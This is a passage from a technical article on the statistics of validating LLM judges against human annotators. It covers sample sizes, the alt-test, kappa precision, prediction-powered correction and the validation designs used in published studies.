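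In all of these variations, every item is equally hard. In practice, people and judges tend to err on the same difficult items and agree on the easy ones, which could reduce the number of items needed. Suppose half the items are so easy that nobody errs, and everyone has a noise of 0.4 on the other half. With four equally common labels and ε = 0.2, a judge that is as good as the annotators would need about 39 items for 80% power in one alt-test comparison, instead of the 50 needed when the noise is 0.2 on every item. This reduction depends on sampling easy and hard items in their usual proportions. If the company sent its annotators only the difficult answers, the same judge would need about 79 items.

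## More annotators or more items

The sample sizes so far are numbers of items, but a company pays for each label. With 300 labels, it could get three labels on each of 100 answers, five on each of 60, or one on each of 300.

### What "three annotators" can mean

A study with "three annotators" may have three labels per item or only three people in total. If the company wants three labels on each of 100 answers, it can ask three people to label all 100, 30 people to label ten each, or 300 people to label one each. Steen and Markert (2021) point out this ambiguity in studies where people rate automatic summaries. Of the 95 studies surveyed in their paper, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, only 26 fully described who rated what.

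Among the replacement tests, the alt-test and the AltRA-Test need at least three labels per item, and the Statistical Turing Test needs at least four, from two groups of two or more people. None of the three can be run on 300 answers with one label each. For the alt-test, Omar and colleagues also required every annotator to have labelled at least 30 items, which would limit the company to ten annotators. The AltRA-Test has no minimum per person.

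In the alt-test, the number of annotators also sets the steps of 1/*m* in which ω can move.

### The alt-test at a fixed cost

Suppose, as before, that each annotator picks the right one of two labels 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the others, and that the judge is equally accurate. The table applies the sample-size formula for one comparison, including the correction for several tests. The first four columns give results for 300 labels, and the last two show what would be required for the judge to have an 80% chance of winning.

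| Annotators | Items | Chance of winning at ε = 0.2 | Chance of winning at ε = 0.1 | Items needed at ε = 0.2 | Labels needed at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 99% | 52% | 47 | 141 |
| 5 | 60 | 77% | 23% | 64 | 320 |
| 10 | 30 | 33% | 8% | 84 | 840 |

Three annotators are by far the best choice. Extra annotators use up labels that could have gone to more items and make the significance threshold stricter. They also produce fewer ties, because four other people split evenly less often than two. The order is the same for a judge that is right 90% of the time. At ε = 0.1, its chances of winning are 96%, 78% and 40%.

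Extra annotators make it harder for a bad judge to pass. The judge's advantage in the alt-test equals its real lead in accuracy multiplied by a factor, which is the chance that most of the remaining annotators are right minus the chance that most are wrong. This factor is 0.60 with three annotators, 0.79 with five and 0.96 with ten. A judge that tosses a coin is 30 percentage points less accurate than these annotators, but with three of them its measured loss is only 18 points. That is within a margin of 0.2, so the judge would usually pass if the company labelled several thousand items. With five annotators, its measured loss is 24 points, which exceeds the margin, so labelling more items makes it more likely to fail.

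A smaller margin would also exclude this judge. If the company will accept a real loss of 20 points in accuracy, however many annotators it hires, the margin should be about 0.12 with three annotators, 0.16 with five and 0.19 with ten. A judge as good as the annotators would then need about 130, 100 and 90 items, respectively, for an 80% chance of winning a comparison. Extra annotators can therefore reduce the number of items, but the number of labels rises from about 390 to 510 and 910. This is worthwhile only if items are harder to find than annotators, as with scans of a rare disease.

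### Extra labels in the AltRA-Test

In Omar and colleagues' simulations with 200 items, increasing the number of labels per item from 3 to 12 raised the pass rate for better judges from 96% to 99% and lowered it for worse judges from 2% to 1%. The effect was larger with 100 items, but going from 3 to 12 labels per item quadruples the cost.

With the same total of 600 labels, better judges in their simulation passed 96% of the time with 200 items and three labels per item, and 88% of the time with 100 items and six labels per item.

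Extra labels help little because the test draws only a panel of three from them. With more labels, the estimated gap between the panels varies less from one study to the next. But each bootstrap sample still contains newly drawn panels of three, so the uncertainty the test allows for stays about the same. Larger panels brought only modest gains, and Omar and colleagues consider three the most efficient size.

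The number of annotators sharing the labelling also made hardly any difference in the simulations, but that may be too optimistic for real annotators. The simulated annotators had different biases but the same noise level, so none of them could be unusually careless.

### Three studies of human ratings

Researchers faced the same budget problem before LLM judges existed, when they paid people to rate the output of competing systems. Their goal was to find the better system rather than to test whether a judge could replace a person. Their advice on whether to spend the money on more annotators or more items seems contradictory.

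Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 117 system comparisons from papers at a 2019 conference. Most experiments used 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was the most common choice. To see what this design can detect, they estimated from several large datasets how much ratings vary between items and between raters, then simulated experiments with the same variation. In the noisier setting, typical of most of the datasets, three workers and 100 items gave too little power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In the less noisy setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

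Card and colleagues conclude that studies need larger samples, particularly more workers per item. Ten ratings per item cost more than three times as much as three ratings, so their advice supports spending more but doesn't show that a fixed budget should go to extra workers instead of extra items.

Steen and Markert studied the effect of the total number of annotators. They collected ratings from 60 annotators on summaries of 100 news articles, with three annotators for each batch of five articles. They used these ratings to build a statistical model in which annotators differ in how harsh they are and which systems they prefer. They then simulated studies with 100 articles and three ratings per summary, varying only the number of annotators.

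When the same three annotators rated every summary, ordinary significance tests found a difference between equally good systems in about 40% of studies, instead of the intended 5%. If two of the three like one system's style, that preference affects the ratings for all 100 articles and looks like consistent evidence that the system is better. An analysis that allowed for differences between annotators avoided this problem, but its power dropped sharply when there were only a few annotators. For the same total number of ratings, Steen and Markert always found more power when annotators rated different articles, so that each summary had one rating, than when several annotators rated the same summaries.

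Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, also found that one rating on each of *n* documents gave consistently more stable system rankings than two ratings on each of *n*/2. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators for each document. The team repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often a second study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. The comparison covered only one and two ratings per item, and the raters were experts, so crowd workers might give a different result.

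### Why the advice differs

All three results fit a standard formula for the variance of an average rating, or of the average difference between two systems:

variance ≈ (variance between items / number of items) + (variance between annotators / annotators in total) + (remaining variance / number of labels)

For a difference between systems, "variance between annotators" means how much people differ in which system they prefer. With a fixed number of labels, the last term stays the same however the labels are divided. Adding items shrinks the first term, and adding people shrinks the second. Having several people label the same item shrinks neither term unless it brings in people who would not otherwise have taken part.

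The next table gives an example with 300 labels. The variance is 1 between items, 0.1 between annotators and 2 for everything else.

| Items | Labels per item | Annotators in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 5 | 30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3 | 30 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 1 | 30 | 0.12 |

Annotators differ only slightly in this example, but with three annotators the second term is still the largest, so tripling the number of items barely helps until the company also hires more annotators. Once 30 annotators share the work, one label per item is clearly best.

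Riley and colleagues' comparison is about the first term, and Steen and Markert's warning about small teams is about the second. Collecting more labels, as Card and colleagues recommend, reduces the last term. It also reduces the second term if the same workers rate every item.

The second term also matters for replacement tests. The alt-test and the AltRA-Test measure only the uncertainty from the choice of items, so their 5% error rate applies only to the annotators who took part. Suppose a judge is within the margin for only 40% of the people the company might have hired. If the company hires three at random, there is a 35% chance that a majority belong to that group, and the judge would then pass with enough items. Hiring 25 annotators lowers the chance of such a majority to about 15%, whereas labelling more items doesn't change it.

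### When disagreement is part of the answer

The discussion so far has treated disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared answer. But if 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, a researcher may want a model that reproduces this split. With three labels for the joke, the estimated share who find it offensive can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and its standard error is 0.28. The standard error falls to 0.15 with ten labels and 0.05 with 100.

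In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between *N* items and *K* ratings per item. In their simulations, the human ratings and model A's responses follow the same pattern of opinion on each item. Model B's responses are partly noise, so a good evaluation should find that A is better. They based the patterns on real datasets and tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings.

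They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy compares a model's most common response to each item with the most common human response. Total variation compares the full distributions by adding up the differences between the human and model shares of responses in each category. The table gives the smallest budget they tried that was enough to detect the difference when 30% of model B's pattern was noise, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

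| Task | Budget, accuracy | Ratings per item, accuracy | Budget, total variation | Ratings per item, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

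For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were usually best. As the number of ratings per item (*K*) grows, the noise in model B's responses averages out, and its most common response matches the most common human response more often. Accuracy then no longer separates the models, and there are also fewer items to compare them on.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that for every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer are enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. An earlier study by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible for a fixed budget.

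These figures are a poor guide for validating a judge. A budget of 1,000 ratings, at 120 per item, covers only eight comments, which can't represent the variety of comments online. The simulated models also respond *K* times to each item, whereas an LLM judge usually gives one label. The best split also depends on the statistic. At the budgets in the table, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with one to eight ratings per item.

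The advantage of many ratings per item can also be small. In one set of simulations based on the toxic comments, with 2,500 ratings, the better model got the better score on total variation in 86% of studies with one rating per item, 77% with ten and 82% with 100. On accuracy, the figure fell from 86% with one rating per item to 41% with 100.

### When the same people rate many items

*Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It resamples real ratings from datasets that record who rated what, so a harsh rater can stay harsh across items.

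The number of ratings needed often rose when the simulation kept track of who gave each one. On the toxic comments, where the same people rate batches of 20, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. On DICES-350, where the difference between the models was smaller, it took 25,000 ratings when the simulation ignored the raters, and even 50,000 were not enough when it tracked them. This supports Steen and Markert's warning that analyses which ignore the annotators overstate the strength of the evidence.

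The best number of ratings per item also changed. For accuracy, it stayed at 1 on the toxic comments but rose to 40 on DICES-350, up from 1 in the 2025 simulations. For a measure of how far the distributions differ, keeping track of raters raised it from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments and from 40 to 100 on DICES-350. The team recommends that creators of evaluation datasets seriously consider using more annotators per item. But the two methods give such different answers for accuracy on DICES-350 that neither 1 nor 40 is a reliable target.

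### Dividing the company's 300 labels

To decide whether the judge can replace one of three particular people, the company should have those three label the same 100 answers and run the alt-test. To decide whether it can replace a typical annotator from a larger pool, the company should collect three labels on each of 100 answers from about 30 people. Each person then labels only ten answers, which is too few for the alt-test, so the AltRA-Test is the better choice. If the pilot shows that 100 answers give too little power, the company should add new answers, with three labels on each.

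Extra labels per item are useful when the company needs to trust the label on each answer, for example to study where the judge goes wrong. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five is right 94% of the time. Crowd ratings on a fine scale can require many more labels per item. Riley and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation that concluded that a reliable score for a single item requires at least 15 ratings.

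Studying disagreement takes even more labels. The group-by-group version of the AltRA-Test needs at least three labels per item from every group, so comparing two age groups takes at least six labels per answer, and 300 labels cover at most 50 answers. Ten labels per answer would show roughly how opinion divides, but on only 30 answers. A company that wants to study disagreement therefore needs more than 300 labels to get both enough opinions on each answer and enough answers.

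## Human labels needed to measure agreement or correct a judge

Measuring a judge's agreement with people and correcting its average both require human labels on a sample of answers, but the number of labels depends on different factors in each case.

### How precise kappa is

The standard error of Cohen's kappa is approximately

√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / *n*) / (1 − chance agreement)

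The numerator is the standard error of the agreement rate. Dividing it by a number below 1 makes it larger, so kappa is always less precise than the agreement rate. For the two obstetricians and their 20 heart traces, the approximation gives an interval from 0.36 to 1.01, close to the published 0.38 to 1.00.

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80% of *n* items, and chance agreement is 50% because the two labels are equally common. Kappa is then 0.6, and its standard error is 0.8/√*n*.

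| Items | 95% interval for the agreement rate | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | ±0.22 |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±0.16 |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±0.11 |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±0.08 |

An interval of ±0.05 would take about 980 items.

The company's judge matched the majority label on 74 of 100 answers. Its kappa is 0.48, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.65. On a widely used scale, "moderate" agreement starts at 0.41 and "substantial" agreement at 0.61, so the true agreement could be anywhere from below moderate to substantial.

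Testing whether kappa exceeds a threshold uses the same standard error. To show with 80% power that kappa is above 0.6 when it is really 0.75, the company would need about 176 answers. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to users' false medical claims, used this method and calculated that it needed 173 independent items. Because its items came from only ten medical questions, two annotators labelled 480 items, 48 per question, to allow for the grouping. The multiplier for grouped items implies that 480 is enough if the intra-cluster correlation is below about 0.04. At 0.1, the 480 items would be equivalent to only about 84 independent ones. The judge's kappa was 0.87, and its margin of error would be about ±0.11 even with 84 independent items.

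For ratings on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the texts. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the number of annotations needed to estimate it. The bound gives a sample size at which the estimate falls within a chosen error of the true value with a chosen probability. It assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, that the sample is large enough for the central limit theorem, and that the true value is not close to 1. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 follow a bell curve only roughly.

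The usual large-sample formula for two raters requires about 100 texts to estimate an intraclass correlation of 0.7 to within ±0.1, and about 216 to estimate one of 0.5 with the same precision.

### Rare labels

Suppose the company is looking for a dangerous kind of mistake that occurs in 6% of its chatbot's answers. A random sample of 50 answers contains about three such mistakes on average, and there is a 5% chance that it contains none. With three cases, the judge's measured detection rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Finding 50 cases takes more than 800 random answers, and even then a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of ±11 points.

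Kappa also becomes less precise when few answers are flagged. If the judge and a person each flag 6% of answers, they agree on 89% by chance and must agree on more than 95% to reach a kappa of 0.6. The kappa formula divides by one minus the chance agreement, which is now 0.11 instead of 0.5. The interval is about ±0.36 with 100 answers and ±0.18 with 400, so the company needs about five times as many answers to get the same precision as in the balanced case.

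Having people label mainly the answers that the judge flags works well for estimating how many flags are correct, but not for estimating how many mistakes the judge misses. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. About half of its flags are then correct, and only 1.3% of the unflagged answers contain a mistake. With 500 random answers, the estimated share of mistakes caught has a standard error of 0.073. Labeling 100 flagged and 400 unflagged answers instead, weighted by how common each group is, lowers it only to 0.071. The estimate still depends on the missed mistakes, which are rare among the unflagged answers.

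If the company labelled only flagged answers, it would never find a missed mistake, and the detection rate would look perfect.

### Choosing which items people label

Stratified sampling divides the items into groups, or strata, and samples from each group separately. This makes an estimate more precise if the judge is much more reliable in some groups than in others.

In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (2026), Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues measured how many human labels are needed to estimate agreement with LLM judges that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. They added one human label at a time and stopped when the 95% interval narrowed to ±0.05. They tried three models on three collections and averaged ten runs. With simple random sampling, estimating kappa took 368 to 518 labels on two of the collections and 950 to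 1,298 on the third.

The best single predictor of a judge's mistakes was the label it had assigned, so the study stratified by that label. On the first two collections, this reduced the number of human labels needed to estimate kappa by up to 20%, from 420 to 335. On the third, it increased the number for every model, in one case from 1,298 to 3,025. The judges had labeled over 85% of those documents irrelevant, which left few in the other strata. For one model, the average estimates of kappa were 0.148 and 0.130, while the true value was 0.211, so both errors exceeded the intended margin.

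Merlo and colleagues report needing up to 85% fewer human labels to estimate the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's grade and the person's. In the best case, the number of labels fell from about 824 to 115. With strata based on the assigned label alone, the reduction for this measure ranged from 12% to 76%. A company estimating kappa should expect a much smaller reduction.

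Other methods choose individual items. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* compares seven:

- random sampling
- stratified sampling
- query by committee, which favours items that several models label differently
- a stratified version of query by committee
- cluster sampling, which groups similar items and draws from each group
- maximum-variation sampling, which looks for items that differ as much as possible
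- density-based sampling, which takes account of how many similar items surround each one

Cluster sampling did best. It improved precision over random sampling by up to 41%, according to the abstract, and by up to 31% for small budgets, according to the team's poster. Both figures are maximums, so a typical gain would be smaller.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses other language models as stand-ins for people to choose which items people label. The judge and several other models first rate every item, and the method calculates how well the judge agrees with those models overall. It then draws 20 random subsets, and people label only the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure.

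In tests on 15 sets of human ratings with five judges and 5 to 50 labels, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random sampling. Reaching the same error took 32.5% fewer labels. In one medical example, 25 expert labels were as effective as 50, which would save about $1,040 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour. The improvement was 27% for the intraclass correlation but 9% for Krippendorff's alpha.

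These gains are averages over many trials. The selected subset beat a random one in only 54% of individual trials, and in about half of them with 50 labels. The method also assumes that a subset that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models also misrepresents the judge's agreement with people. Because the subset isn't random, the ordinary confidence interval no longer applies. Unell and colleagues aim to improve the single estimate when labels are very scarce, not the interval. With a budget of 200 labels, a random sample is the safer choice.

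### How a small sample corrects a large one

To learn what share of its chatbot's answers is acceptable, the company can use a method called prediction-powered inference. It works like this.

1. The judge labels all 50,000 answers. Suppose it accepts 60%.
2. People label a random sample of 200 and accept 53%.
3. The company looks up the judge's labels for the same 200 answers. The judge accepted 64% of them.
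4. On the sample, the judge's figure is 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 from 60 gives a corrected share of 49%.

The sample only has to be random, so that the judge's average error on the sample is a fair estimate of its average error on all the answers. The sample doesn't need to show why the judge is wrong.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from step 4. Its size depends on how much the difference between human and judge labels varies from answer to answer. If that difference varies more than the human labels themselves, the judge makes the estimate worse. A refinement therefore gives the judge's labels a weight:

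corrected average = human average + weight × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the 49% above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. For the earlier judge, which accepts 90% of acceptable answers and 30% of unacceptable ones, the best weight is 0.625 if half the answers are acceptable. That weight gives a corrected share of 50.5% with a standard error of 0.028, compared with 0.031 for a weight of 1 and 0.035 for the 200 human labels alone.

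Kim uses the doubly robust estimator, a closely related method from the study of missing data. It fills in each of the 49,800 missing human labels with a prediction based on the judge's label, then adjusts for the prediction errors on the labelled answers, weighting each error by the inverse of that answer's chance of selection. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. Because the company sets the selection chances, bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If every answer has the same chance of selection and the prediction is the judge's label, the result is the same as in the four steps above.

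For this judge, the correction by Lee and colleagues subtracts 0.30 and divides by 0.60. It uses human labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates. The table compares the approaches for a 95% interval of ±5 points, assuming random samples and so many judge labels that they add no uncertainty.

| True share acceptable | Human labels alone | Prediction-powered inference, best weight | Correction by error rates |
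|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 240 | 640 |
| 90% | 138 | 105 | 435 |

Correcting this judge's results by its error rates takes more human labels than using no judge. Lee and colleagues' figure of about 200 labels is for a case where the judge accepts 30% of all answers, the same rate at which it wrongly accepts unacceptable ones. The corrected share of acceptable answers is therefore zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

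An advantage of their method is that the labelled answers don't have to come from the same mix as the rest. If the company has labels from last month, when 50% of answers were acceptable, it can use them this month when 70% are, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference would be biased here. Lee and colleagues also suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each type to work out how many acceptable and unacceptable answers to label. When 90% of answers are truly acceptable, the best split takes about 425 labels, a random sample takes 435, and equal numbers take 640.

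### How many human labels a correction saves

The saving depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, the R² introduced earlier. Kim starts with the number of human labels that the study would need without a judge. Rearranged, the formula is

human labels needed = (1 − squared correlation) / (1/target − squared correlation / judge labels)

where the target is that starting number. With a target of 200, a squared correlation of 0.70 and 2,000 judge labels, this is 0.30 / (0.005 − 0.00035), which gives the 65 labels mentioned earlier. If the company can afford 100 human labels, about 400 judge labels are enough.

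Adding judge labels has diminishing returns. No number of them can reduce the human labels needed below the target times (1 − squared correlation), which is 60 in this example. With a weak judge, extra judge labels help very little. For a target of 100 and a squared correlation of 0.1, going from 200 to 400 judge labels lowers the number of human labels needed from 95 to 92. With a squared correlation of 0.8, the same increase lowers it from 33 to 25.

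The squared correlation must be estimated from a pilot or an earlier study, and overestimating it makes the study too small. If the company plans for 0.70 and collects 65 human labels, but the true value is 0.50, its estimate is only as precise as one from about 126 human labels, instead of the planned 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces the evalstats software package, tested how much these corrections help in simulated comparisons between systems. At a squared correlation of 0.4, the human labels were worth about 1.5 times their number. This multiple was about 2.3 at 0.6 and could be as low as 1.06 at 0.2. The paper recommends aiming for at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and not using a judge below 0.2. It also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system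 or condition, and evalstats will not calculate corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

By this standard, the company's judge is barely worth using. Its squared correlation with the majority label is about 0.23, so using it with 100 labelled answers would be about as useful as having 130 labelled answers without it. It still passes the alt-test at ε = 0.15 with a perfect winning rate. The judge is about as good as one annotator, but the annotators often disagree, so that isn't enough to make it a good predictor of the majority label.

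Collecting more human labels where the judge is weaker can further reduce the total needed. In Kim's example, two groups of 500 items have squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 if both groups are sampled at the same rate. The reduction reaches 12.9% when the groups differ very strongly, but is just over 2% when the squared correlations are 0.6 and 0.3.

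*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) has people label more of the items on which the model is less confident, then corrects for the uneven sampling. Depending on the task, this method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The result applies to yes-or-no scores, items sampled at random with equal probability, and unbiased methods. If the judge's scores match the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, the squared correlation between the two sets of scores can't exceed 0.5. No unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels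 by more than 1 / (1 − squared correlation), which in this case is at most 2.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge mislabels ten. In the best case, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so only half of its flags are correct. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and the human labels are worth 1.8 times their number. If the chatbot and the judge both made fewer mistakes, in equal numbers, the factor would approach 2 without reaching it.

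High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that accepts 90% of these answers at random agrees with the true scores 82% of the time, and its average is correct. But its labels contain no information about which answers are wrong, so the company would need as many human labels as before.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With yes-or-no scores from judges such as GPT-4, the best possible factor stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. When they used the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for one model that was about 5% less accurate than the judge and stayed below 2 for models closer to or above the judge's level. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't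 depend on the choice of models.

The limit applies to fewer cases than the paper's subtitle, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", suggests. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can multiply the value of human labels by up to 4. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a company uses a strong model to check a cheap one. Kim's example, in which 65 labels replace 200, is a threefold gain. With yes-or-no scores, that gain would require a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the chatbot. Uneven sampling can also exceed the limit, though stratified sampling rarely gained more than a factor of 2 either in the paper's experiments on strong models.

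### Replacing people or keeping them in the estimate

Kim objects to the usual practice of measuring agreement, declaring the judge valid and discarding the human labels. High agreement doesn't show that the judge and the people are rating the same thing, and it can hide large differences within a task. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects of a conversation. Kim would keep the human labels in the final estimate, where even a mediocre judge adds some precision.

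The 2024 study of unconfident annotations used an odds ratio to measure whether a feature of a text made a certain label more or less likely. The feature made the label less likely in the human annotations but more likely in the model's, even though this was the task where the model agreed with people most, with a kappa of 0.57.

High agreement can increase the risk of a false finding. In the evalstats simulations, two systems were equally good but the judge was biased towards one. With ratings on a five-point scale, tests on the judge's raw scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small, consistent bias is more likely to look statistically significant when the judge has little random noise. With yes-or-no labels, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Corrected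 tests kept the rate near 5%.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, want a rigorous way to justify using a model's labels after people have annotated only a modest number of items. Such a justification is useful because a corrected average doesn't show whether the judge is right about any single answer, so it can't help a company that uses its judge to block unacceptable answers before customers see them. A corrected average also applies only to the set of answers that the company sampled from. As Dorner and colleagues point out, a judge's bias can differ from one evaluated model to the next, so each new chatbot needs fresh human labels.

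Kim has the better argument, though, when the goal is to report an average. The alt-test measures how often the judge's labels match people's, not the direction of its mistakes. The company's judge disagrees with the majority on 26 of 100 answers. If all 26 were unacceptable answers that it accepted, the judge would put the share of acceptable answers at 76% when the true figure is 50%, and it would still pass at ε = 0.15.

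If the company draws its 100 answers at random from the 50,000, it can use the same human labels both to run a replacement test and to correct the average. It shouldn't also use them to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then do better on those 100 answers than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

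## Sample sizes used in published validations

The company's 100 answers and three annotators are close to the norm in published research. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people rated long generated texts. The medians were 170 items and three annotators, and the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. None of the papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Card and colleagues found that most experiments in 2019 used 100 items or fewer, so typical samples may have grown a little since then.

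Many papers omit details needed to judge the sample. Mei and colleagues found that 15% of papers gave no sample size and 23% gave no number of annotators. Of the papers with several annotators, only 51% reported how well they agreed. These figures cover all kinds of human evaluation, but the team saw no obvious improvement in papers that used people to check an LLM judge. Their own paper is inconsistent about its annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions, giving 81% in the methods section and 73% in a passage it offers as a template for good reporting.

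A survey like this can show common practices and gaps in reporting, but not whether 170 items are enough, because nobody knows which of the 284 papers reached the right conclusion.

*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of another field, found similar gaps. Five papers did not report how well their annotators agreed, and in one case people had labelled only 50 of 68,000 posts. A sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and more than a third of such samples would miss a category that makes up 2% of the posts. The precision would be almost the same for 5,000 posts, because it depends mostly on how many items are labelled, not on what fraction they are of the total.

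### Five designs from 2026

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had judges decide whether answers to maths problems were correct, with and without the accompanying explanations. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* used a judge to score how models handle questions with true and with false assumptions, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* used one to label generated texts. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used a judge to rate how technical and how helpful a chatbot's answers were. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used one to classify how models respond when a user disagrees with them.

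| Study | Items | Annotators | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 40 | 19 students, 16 ratings each | Cohen's kappa | 0.48 and 0.50, which the paper calls high |
| *Don't `Well, Actually' Me* | 74 and 72 | 3 graduate students | Alt-test, ε = 0.15 | Pass on both sets, ω = 1 |
| *Sampling More, Getting Less* | 100 | 3 authors | Accuracy | 80.9% |
| *Beyond Third-Person Audits* | 198 | 5 people (4 of them authors), 3 per item | Spearman correlation | 0.56 (technicality), 0.42 (helpfulness) |
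| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 320, with a second label on 100 | 2 experts | Cohen's kappa, among others | On the hardest label, 0.52 with a person and 0.54 between people |

Only the alt-test gives a yes-or-no verdict. The other four studies use measures with no built-in pass mark.

A kappa of 0.5 is moderate on the scale mentioned earlier. Zhu and colleagues also used their 40 questions to choose settings for the judges. For answers with an explanation, they preferred a judge that answers directly (0.501) to one that reasons first (0.488), but 40 questions are far too few to establish such a small difference. For answers without one, the gap was much larger, at 0.481 with reasoning and 0.065 without. Part of that gap arises because they balanced the sample between cases that judges without reasoning had got right and cases they had got wrong. This makes such judges right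 only about half the time on the sample, so they can hardly agree beyond chance with students who are right 84% of the time.

The alt-test needed fewer than 75 items per set because the judge matched or outperformed every annotator, and the largest corrected p-value was 0.008. On the questions with false assumptions, however, one student did at least as well as the judge on only 40% of items, while the other two each did so on 83%. That student may have read the scale differently. Because the same student's ratings make up half of the reference for the other two comparisons, this pass is weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. The students also skipped one of the paper's four benchmarks, a set of questions about cancer, because it required medical expertise, so the validation doesn't cover the judge's scores on that benchmark.

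*Beyond Third-Person Audits* validated its judge on 5% of one model's answers, or 198 answers. A fixed percentage is a poor rule, because 5% of 400 answers would have been only 20. With 198 answers, the 95% intervals for the Spearman correlation between the judge's and people's ratings run from roughly 0.45 to 0.65 for technicality and from 0.29 to 0.54 for helpfulness. Spearman correlation compares only how the ratings order the answers, so a judge that rated every answer one point too high could get the same correlations.

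The last study in the table compares the judge with a second expert, as a good validation should. However, a kappa of 0.54 from 100 items has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the judge could be noticeably better or worse than the second expert. On items where the two experts agreed, which should have been the clear cases, the judge matched them only 45% of the time. This points to a problem with the judge, although the paper suggests that the fine distinctions between the four labels are hard for everyone. With the four labels merged into two, the judge matched the experts 85% of the time.

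A better design can help more than extra items. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) used a judge to compare generated images under four conditions. Its first human check could not have detected a bias in the judge smaller than about 0.45. For the second, two annotators labelled images from the same 40 prompts under every condition, so each annotator's strictness cancelled out of the comparisons. This check found a bias of about 0.35 in one condition.

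### Ten ratings per person

*STATe-of-Thoughts* used 288 crowd workers to pick the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each worker rated ten pairs from a pool of 50, so each pair received about 58 votes. Ten pairs per worker were too few for ω to be useful. The judge's ρ was 0.841.

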